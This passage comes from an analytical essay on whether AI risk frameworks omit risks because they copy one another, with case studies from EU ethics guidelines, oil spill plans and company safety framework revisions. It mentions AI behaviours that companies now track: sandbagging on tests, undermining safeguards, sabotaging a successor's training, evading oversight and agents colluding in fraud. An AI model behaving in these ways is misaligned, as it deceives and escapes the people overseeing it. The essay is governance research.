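A risk that AI documents leave out may still be subject to general laws, which the federal collection mostly excludes. For example, making a biological weapon is a crime whether or not a chatbot helped, and competition law restricts monopolies in software as it does in other industries. Some national security documents may also be secret.

The experts rated finance, for example, as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the federal documents on any broad area of risk mention the sector. Banks are already heavily regulated, so Hung and colleagues don't conclude that finance lacks protection, but they think AI could bring problems that the older rules may not fully address, such as decisions nobody can explain and manipulation by algorithms.

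California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both address loss of control, so misalignment is better covered than it appears from 38 federal documents alone, at least for the largest developers.

The objection is less convincing for multi-agent risks. If pricing systems at two companies learned to keep prices high without any person arranging it, a court would have to decide whether the companies had made an agreement. Hung and colleagues note that the rules on agents' contracts and on who is liable for the harm agents cause remain underdeveloped.

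Existing law also has gaps for concentration of power. Competition law can stop a company from abusing its market position, but it was not designed to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens. Constitutions and courts are supposed to do that, but how well they work varies greatly between countries.

Nobody has yet checked the 24 risks against general law. Researchers could take a specific accident, such as trading agents at several banks setting off a market crash, and work out which rules would have prevented it, who would have enforced them, and who would have had to pay. This would work better than counting mentions, since a law can apply to a risk without naming it.

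## Whether copying causes the neglect

Copying explains why a risk is missing from a document only if the writers would otherwise have included it. None of the 12 company policies that METR compared lists concentration of power as a threat model, and some of those companies probably borrowed from one another. But each company might have left this risk out even without borrowing.

### What the claim requires

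The causal claim is that a risk missing from an influential early document stays missing from later ones that would otherwise have included it. Researchers can often find out whether writers used an earlier document, and they can see which risks the writers left out. They can only estimate what the writers would have done without it, by looking at similar organisations that didn't use it:

effect of copying = (share of borrowers who omit the risk) − (share of similar non-borrowers who omit it)

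Suppose 100 hospitals base their AI policies on a template that omits some risk, and 90 of their policies omit it too. This doesn't show that copying caused the omissions, because the hospitals might have left the risk out anyway. If 85 of 100 similar hospitals that wrote their own policies also omit it, the template accounts for about five of the 90 omissions.

Copying can explain little of a risk's neglect if most writers who don't copy also leave it out. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the research lists in the AI Risk Repository, which excludes documents that only repeat someone else's taxonomy. If 93% of writers who don't copy leave these risks out, copying can raise that share by at most seven percentage points. The limit is 16 points if we use only the lists from 2024 and 2025. Copying could explain much more of the neglect of concentration of power, which 41% of the research lists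 include.

The research lists are only a rough baseline. Researchers also read each other's work, and a researcher who wants a complete list will include more risks than an official writing a bill about one agency.

### What would test it

A good test would follow one risk along a known line of borrowing.

1. Find an early document that omits a risk, and later documents whose writers are known to have used it, for example from drafts or acknowledgements.
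2. Find similar organisations that wrote at about the same time without using it.
3. Compare how often the two groups omit the risk, leaving out any document written before the risk was widely known.
4. See what happens if the early document's authors later add the risk. If the borrowers soon add it too and the other organisations don't, copying is the likeliest explanation.

No published study appears to have done this for AI documents. Memon and colleagues came closest in their study of school guidance, but they traced only three states' text to a known template.

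The number of documents needed depends on how strong the effect is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 29 documents in each group. For a difference between 90% and 85%, they would need about 680. There are far too few frontier safety frameworks for this, so drafts and interviews are a more promising way to study them than statistics.

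### Other reasons to leave a risk out

Writers may omit a risk for reasons that have nothing to do with copying, and these reasons should leave different traces.

| Reason | Possible example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is new | Collusion between AI agents | Borrowers and non-borrowers add it at about the same time |
| It is hard to measure | Highly persuasive AI | Writers mention it but explain why they set no threshold |
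| Nobody is clearly responsible | An accident involving several companies' agents | Each organisation expects another to deal with it |
| It is politically disputed | Unequal shares of the gains from AI | It disappears during negotiations |
| It is costly to the author | A danger that would require a company to stop training | Companies omit it and outsiders include it |
| The writers think it unlikely | Superintelligence | Drafting records show that they discussed and rejected it |

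In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it had left this ability out of its commitments because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five company frameworks, that poor understanding is a bad reason to set a danger aside. They would accept the omission if Anthropic had shown that the chance of a catastrophe from persuasion was below a stated figure. Anthropic knew about the risk, so copying is a poor explanation for its omission.

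Collman and colleagues also suspect that companies play down risks because an honest estimate of the total risk would deter investors and make policymakers ask whether the companies should exist. This is an argument from incentives, and the reviewers already believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster.

One detail in their review gives the argument some support. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training if necessary. None of the other four frameworks included this promise, and Anthropic later removed it. The other companies may have borrowed the cheaper parts of the first framework and left out the expensive ones. If so, cost would explain some gaps better than copying does, though one example can't establish a pattern.

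These reasons can also combine with copying. One company may omit a risk because it is expensive to address, and a second may then omit it because it used the first company's list. In that case, copying would have caused the omission only at the second company.

### Risks that already have rules

Hung and colleagues suggest that US federal documents give more attention to risks, such as privacy and the security of AI systems, that fit an established regulatory category. They contrast these with multi-agent risks, which have no such "template". They expect the documents to mention the familiar risks more often and, particularly for the public sector, to cover them in more practical detail.

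Their figures support the first half of this. Privacy appears in 184 documents and system security in even more, while multi-agent risks are rarely mentioned. But only 26% of the documents that mention privacy describe clear measures, and only 22% of those that mention system security do. Of the 23 risks that appear, these two rank 15th and 17th for detail. AI pursuing its own goals, which hardly fits an older category, also gets clear measures in 26% of the documents that mention it. The figure is higher for discrimination, at 43%, which does have a long legal history. So an established category may help a risk get mentioned, but the overall figures give little reason to think it brings more detail.

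An official may use an established risk category because it is convenient, not because she is copying another framework. If she writes about privacy, she can cite laws that already define personal data and set out procedures for handling it. She could do this even if nobody had ever published an AI policy. Officials in two agencies who both do this will write similar passages without having read each other's work. The similarity would support the claim that copying causes neglect only if the officials had taken their lists of risks from earlier AI documents.

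The explanation is also hard to test because an existing law can have the opposite effect. Hung and colleagues point out that officials may write less about a risk to avoid overlapping with rules that already cover it. American competition law is more than a century old, yet few of the documents mention concentration of power. Officials may have thought that law was enough, or they may not have considered the risk at all. Hung and colleagues also suggest limited technical expertise and a wish to keep rules flexible as possible reasons for thin coverage. Their study wasn't designed to distinguish between these reasons, and it doesn't test for copying.

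### How the EU's experts cut back long-term risks

How one group of writers reduced its coverage of a risk is unusually well documented. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) and asked them to write ethics guidelines. They published a draft in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019, and several people involved have described what happened in between.

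AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI", which covers identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The longer-term concerns include conscious AI, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that such developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, and it recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty. It also said its members hadn't agreed on this subsection and asked the public for comments.

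The final version keeps a short passage on longer-term concerns and calls for regular assessment of them, but the experts moved the specific examples into a footnote and added that many people consider these unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* exaggerates in reporting that the section disappeared completely.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, criticised the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes his complaint that they are "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and ignore long-term risks. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. These included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control.

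Metzinger wrote that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chairman, gently asked whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. According to Metzinger, the group deleted three of the red lines and weakened the rest, which became "critical concerns". The public draft from December already used that heading, so at least part of the change probably happened before outsiders saw anything, and a researcher who compared only the two published versions would miss that part.

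Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies and their lobbying associations and only four experts in ethics, but the opposition to long-term risks also came from academics. They report that Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. Floridi calls such scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible" in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*.

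Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a similar account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence was among the group's most controversial subjects, and opinions often didn't follow the division between industry, academia and civil society. The more than 500 people who commented on the draft were also split.

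Another member replied to Metzinger's account in a 2022 discussion on Nexa, an Italian mailing list about the internet and society. He recalled that the group had two pages on superintelligence and conscious machines, and that nearly everyone found these ideas as credible as the chemtrails conspiracy theory. He said that including the pages would have made the subject look respectable, while dropping it entirely would have exposed the group to criticism. They cut the pages and added the footnote, with only a couple of members against. He said he changed the footnote's wording from "science fiction" to "unrealistic" after consulting colleagues.

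This member also says that Metzinger came to few meetings and that his red lines were about superintelligence and conscious machines. The draft fits Metzinger's description better here, since its list of critical concerns also includes weapons and citizen scoring. But Smuha notes that every member signed the guidelines and none used the right to publish a dissenting opinion. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he had worked with him on text that the group didn't use.

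The accounts disagree about how much industry was to blame for the loss of the red lines. They agree that the group discussed long-term risks and chose to cover them less. Most of the evidence suggests that many members found these risks implausible.

The experts did borrow from earlier documents. For instance, they took the term "explicability" from *AI4People*, a 2018 framework by Floridi and others. But they still put long-term risks in the draft. Floridi worked on both documents, so if both had left out long-term risks, a researcher could easily have blamed copying when one person's opinion might have explained both omissions.

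Copying could still have passed the group's decision on to others. A company that based its policy on the final guidelines would have started from a text that barely discusses long-term risks, and might never have heard of the argument behind it. Comparing policies based on the December draft with those based on the final version would be a fairly good test of the causal claim, if researchers could find enough organisations that worked from the draft.

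### The oil companies' walruses

Other industries have also copied plans, and a real disaster has tested some of those plans. In April 2010 a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and releasing oil for 87 days. That June, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives questioned the heads of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell about their plans for such a spill. Its chairman, Edward Markey, said the five companies' plans were 90% identical. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. Three gave a phone number for the same wildlife expert, who had died years earlier.

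The companies had similar plans because they had used the same contractor, not necessarily because they had read each other's. In *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission that investigated the spill found that half of BP's appendix on natural resources came from government websites. Nobody seems to have checked whether the material applied to the Gulf.

The plans did include very large spills. BP's worst case was 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the actual flow. BP had told regulators it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, but the government estimated that skimming ships collected about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels released, or roughly 1,700 barrels a day. None of the companies had equipment ready to cap a well at that depth. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the subcommittee that the industry was not well equipped to handle such spills, so it concentrated on preventing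 them.

Copying probably didn't make this spill worse. Only BP's plan was tested, and the other four would have been just as similar if the well had never failed. A plan that BP wrote from scratch would probably also have lacked a capping system, because nobody had built one for immediate use. Copying may have done harm indirectly, since regulators who kept seeing the same assurances had less reason to question them, and no company had a better plan for the others to learn from. The hearing doesn't establish either effect.

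### Britain's influenza plan

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was written for influenza. It mostly covered how to cope with an outbreak that nobody could stop, with little on preventing infections through mass testing or lockdowns. The government largely abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

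UK officials had considered new infectious diseases other than influenza, but they badly underestimated them. Their worst case for such a disease was a few hundred deaths at most, compared with more than 800,000 for influenza. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. A researcher who only counted mentions in the government's risk assessments would have recorded this risk as covered.

This is a weaker example of copying than the oil companies' plans. All four UK nations relied on one influenza strategy, and local planners worked from it, but the main failure was that the government didn't revise it for nearly a decade, which is closer to path dependence. The Inquiry also criticised groupthink among officials and their scientific advisers. British officials had held an exercise in 2016 about an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, so they had a chance to notice that the influenza strategy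 didn't fit.

The Inquiry thought better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and costs. It doesn't say how much of the damage came from relying on a shared plan, as opposed to poor advice, slow decisions or underfunded services. Parts of the influenza work also proved useful, since the government based the Coronavirus Act 2020 on emergency legislation that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic.

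### When copying spreads concern

The argument so far has compared a framework that copies another with a more complete one that its writers might have produced themselves. But many organisations would have written nothing if they had no framework to copy. Suppose a company has no policy on four serious dangers and then adopts a rival's framework that covers two of them. It still misses two that a careful team might have found, but it now covers two that it previously ignored.

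Something like this happened with catastrophic misuse. Microsoft's early AI principles were a short list of general values such as fairness and privacy. Its later frontier framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks and follows the same basic method as Anthropic's. California and New York then legally required large developers to have such frameworks.

This argument also needs a comparison, because the companies might have become concerned without copying one another. Several had promised the White House in July 2023, before Anthropic published its policy, that they would test their models for biological and cyber risks. Their own tests later gave them further reasons to worry. So it is hard to say how much of the concern came from copying, though the spread of the method is easier to trace.

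Copying a framework doesn't guarantee concern about the same dangers either. Cohere adopted a similar form but left out biological weapons.

Even so, the case that copying spread attention to severe risks is at least as strong as the case that it suppressed attention to them. Both can be true, since a company may copy an early framework's coverage of weapons along with its omission of concentration of power.

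### How far the evidence goes

Copying plausibly caused the neglect of catastrophic risks in general ethics principles, but this has not been proven. Writers certainly borrowed from one another, as the G20 did from the OECD. But Schiff and colleagues report that the documents that discussed existential threats largely dismissed them, and the EU's experts cut their own text on purpose. Disbelief probably explains more of the original omissions than copying does. Copying may have carried those omissions into later documents whose writers never considered the question, but nobody has measured how often this happened.

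There is little evidence that companies omit a risk from their frontier safety frameworks because an earlier list omitted it. Companies departed from METR's 2023 proposal when choosing which dangers to list. Anthropic's decision on persuasion was deliberate, and multi-agent risks were so new that most independent writers left them out too.

The case that copying the method contributes to the neglect is somewhat stronger. Capability thresholds usually apply to one model at a time, so harmless-looking agents could collude, or a government could use an ordinary model against its critics, without crossing one. To cover these risks, a company would have to add a different kind of test or commitment, which takes more work than adding another danger to the list. This could help explain why no company in METR's comparison treats multi-agent risks or concentration of power as a main threat, but it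 is an inference, because no company has given it as a reason.

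## How new risks enter established frameworks

Companies revise their frontier safety frameworks often, so they have many chances to add a missing risk. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. But companies have also used these revisions to remove or merge categories.

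### Routes into a framework

An incident can force a company to reconsider its framework. In August 2026, after a security breach involving Hugging Face, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging its models by the existing framework, so it had changed its safeguards before its list of risks.

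A new test result also contributed to the rewrite. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* names the model as OpenAI's first to reach that level. OpenAI had defined the level well over a year earlier. A test can show that a listed danger has become real, but someone has to think of the danger before writing the test.

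A law can make a company address a new risk, though perhaps in a document other than its main framework. California's Senate Bill 53, from September 2025, covers some cyberattacks, for example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold, and the company deals with the law's definitions in separate compliance documents. Someone who reads only the main policy could therefore conclude that Anthropic ignores a risk it has to address elsewhere. OpenAI also has a separate compliance framework, but Google DeepMind apparently does not, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

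Outside critics have had less visible success. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, rejected the company's argument and quoted an assessment by OpenAI's own o3 model that favoured restoring persuasion at least as a research category. OpenAI didn't restore it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Critics may have had more influence that April, when Anthropic added a statement that it might still consider pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, so we can't tell whether criticism prompted them.

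Scheduled reviews give developers another chance to add a risk they left out, even if nothing has gone wrong. Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year and has published a new version every seven to nine months. The April 2026 version added a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control.

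A company can also address a new danger in a separate document. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* explains that the company changed its usage policy to stop people from using its models to find better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Changing a usage policy is quicker than rewriting a whole framework, but it mainly restricts customers rather than obliging the company itself to act, as a capability threshold does.

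### What three companies added and dropped

| Company | Added | Removed, merged or downgraded | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Deceptive alignment (February 2025), harmful manipulation (September 2025), stealth and situational awareness (April 2026) | Misalignment, merged with automated AI research (April 2026) | 3.1, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Five research categories (April 2025) | Persuasion (April 2025) | 2, April 2025, with a rewrite under way in August 2026 |
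| Anthropic | Automated AI research (October 2024), sabotage by AI systems (February 2026) | Autonomous replication (October 2024), cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons (February 2026) | 3.4, July 2026 |

Frameworks disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI's original framework had a "Critical" level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 the company decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to meet those criteria. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

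Five months later Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation", the misuse of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative said the company had developed new tests for this, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels the threshold for this risk "exploratory" and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

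A slow harm might well fail to meet OpenAI's requirement that a danger be immediate or irreversible, so the two companies could agree about the facts and still make opposite decisions. The requirement that a danger be measurable could exclude even more. No accepted test exists for what happens when thousands of agents from different companies interact, so a company that lists only measurable dangers will tend to leave this one out, however serious it is. OpenAI partly avoids the problem with its research categories. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new attention to threats such as autonomous replication, while the changes worried others.

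Anthropic gave much less explanation for dropping cyber operations. Its previous policy said that AI able to automate sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". The February 2026 version removed cyber operations without settling either. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found no explanation for this or for the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the policy, Anthropic says only that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

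Version 3.4 also has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December 2026. Yet two days earlier, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) had reported that the company was delaying a model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. This is the reverse of the usual decoupling, because Anthropic acted on a danger when its policy didn't require it to. But without a threshold, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether six weeks was enough or whether Anthropic would do the same next time.

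### Revisions that move in the same direction

The three companies have also made similar changes to how their frameworks treat autonomy. Autonomous replication was one of METR's two main examples in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy treated it as a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because the company no longer thought the abilities it had described required stricter safeguards. OpenAI made autonomous replication a research category in April 2025. "Autonomy" was one of four areas in Google DeepMind's first framework (2024), but it isn't a separate area in the latest one.

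All three then gave more attention to AI systems that work against their developers' oversight. OpenAI created research categories for undermining safeguards and for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic added sabotage, such as a model secretly interfering with its successor's training. Google DeepMind added its stealth threshold two months later.

The companies may have learned from the same research, or from one another. Google DeepMind says that a "broader conversation" about frameworks informed its own, and a footnote cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, METR's comparison, and papers from the Frontier Model Forum. The footnote is good evidence that Google DeepMind's staff had read their competitors' lists, but it doesn't show which ideas they took. If they borrowed the concern about oversight, copying brought a neglected agentic risk into a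 framework.

Concentration of power has also begun to appear, but only within another category. Anthropic's threshold for automated research now refers to rapid disruption of the global balance of power. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that all developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with their models. This would make it harder for a few people inside a company to use a very capable model to seize power. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendation if other developers don't. None of the three companies has a threshold for multi-agent risk.

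### How far copying the best parts would go

Companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying one another more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues measured the possible improvement in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores.

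Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The team then imagined a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Its score, which they call the peer ceiling, is

peer ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight × highest score by any company)

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are only two equally weighted criteria, oversight and the search for unknown risks. One company scores 80% and 0%, and another scores 20% and 10%. Their overall scores are 40% and 15%, but a company that copied the better practice each time would score (80 + 10)/2 = 45%. Nearly all of that would come from oversight, because neither company has much to copy on unknown risks.

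For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies have the most to copy from others in governance. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy such arrangements from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed.

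Copying would help less in areas where every company is weak. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, so a company that copied the best of them would also score below 25%. Most scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks. They tend to test for the dangers already on their lists and don't describe how they would notice a new one.

The ceiling also excludes any risk that every company leaves out. A company could adopt every good practice in the 12 frameworks, triple the typical score, and still have no plan for multi-agent risks or concentration of power.

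These scores depend on the criteria, which the team derived from a risk management framework co-written by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. A company with a different but sensible approach could therefore score badly. The study also measures companies' written commitments, not how well they carry them out, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. The low marks for unknown risks are probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because a company either describes a way of looking for such risks or doesn't.

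Anthropic has promised to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's new safeguard if it is much better and costs about the same. But the promise covers only the risks that Anthropic already prioritises.

### Shanghai's test for collusion

Some organisations have gone beyond the common list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers for seven kinds of risk. Six resemble dangers in Western frameworks, and the seventh is collusion between AI systems.

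The laboratory sorted its results into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for ordinary use with monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released further until its makers have dealt with the danger. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

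The collusion test examined fraud in which groups of agents work together to get money or private information through tricks such as impersonation. The researchers found that newer models' safety scores for collusion had gradually declined, as had their scores for cyberattacks and manipulation. Yet collusion is the only area they didn't assign to a zone because, they explain, they can't assess it from the relationship between a model's capability and its risk alone.

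This supports the idea that the shared method, as well as the shared list, makes multi-agent risk hard to include. The team put collusion on its list, designed an experiment and got results, but still had no threshold to apply. A useful threshold might have to depend on how many agents are running, what they can access, and whether they can communicate privately, since two companies could use the same model and face quite different risks.

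The researchers also knew of the Western work, since their introduction cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on frontier risks. They added collusion anyway, which shows that people who read earlier lists don't always repeat their omissions.

### Could documents about agents become templates?

Governments and standards bodies can address agentic risks in separate documents, where they don't have to define each risk by a threshold for a single model. Such a document could cover who gives an agent permission to spend money, how people can stop the agent, and who is responsible if two companies' agents cause an accident together.

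As in the Pólya urn, the first widely read documents of this kind could have a large influence because there is little else to copy. If one of them discussed agents that leak data but left out agents that collude, later writers might do the same.

To find out whether this had happened, researchers would need evidence such as drafts, acknowledgements or an unusual category that reappears. They could collect it from the start, which would be much easier than reconstructing it years later, as they have to do with the ethics principles.

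### Remedies and what they cost

Open-ended searches for risk most directly address the weakness that SaferAI found. A company would give testers a new model but no list of dangers, and ask them what harm they could cause with it or what it might do by itself. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for new areas of severe risk, using its own taxonomies and outside research, but such a general intention is hard to check. Older industries provide some precedent for open-ended searches, but there is little evidence on how many new AI risks these searches would find. Testers with similar training may also overlook the same risks.

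Open-ended searches for new risks make results harder to compare, because companies that follow different leads will get different results. A sensible compromise is to keep the standard tests and spend a fixed share of testing time, such as a fifth, on open-ended searches, so that the rest of the work stays comparable.

Organisations could also draft their own lists of risks before reading anyone else's. The argument for this is mainly theoretical. In the cascade model, organisations that copy one another are wrong far more often than the majority of a group that judges independently. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on AI frameworks. Drafting first would be hard for large developers, whose safety staff have already read their competitors' policies. A hospital or small government agency could more easily ask its own staff what has gone wrong and save their answers before opening a template.

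Organisations that draft their frameworks separately end up with incompatible terms. For overlapping dangers, OpenAI uses "undermining safeguards", Google DeepMind uses "stealth and situational awareness" and Anthropic uses "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". An outsider can't easily tell whether a model that crossed Google DeepMind's threshold would also cross Anthropic's. Organisations could reduce this problem by comparing their lists after the first draft and agreeing on names for the dangers they share, while keeping any danger that only one of them found.

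Publishing reasons for omissions would probably make frameworks easier to compare, and at worst only slightly harder. Critics could dispute OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion, but Williams and Freund had to guess about cyber operations because Anthropic gave no explanation. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a reasonable change unless companies publish their revisions and the reasons for them.

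Anthropic's policy now takes a step in this direction by requiring regular risk reports that include the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. But general criteria are less useful than a specific reason for each omission. A reader might learn that Anthropic considers severity and likelihood but still not know why cyber operations didn't meet the criteria. Reasons can also turn into standard phrases that companies copy from one another, and a company can explain only the omissions it knows about.

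A broad taxonomy can help with that last problem. For each of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository, a company could describe its safeguards or explain why it has none. Multi-agent risk and concentration of power are both on the list, so the company would at least have to consider them. Hung and colleagues' study of US federal documents shows that a checklist can reveal gaps across a large collection, but not that organisations that use a checklist write better frameworks.

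Checklists make documents easier to compare because everyone answers the same questions, but they also spread the taxonomy's omissions. They may encourage token answers too. A company could write one sentence on each of the 24 types and appear to cover everything, so checking for specific measures matters more than counting headings. A blank line for risks that fit none of the types would be easy to add, and whoever maintains the taxonomy could use the answers to update it.
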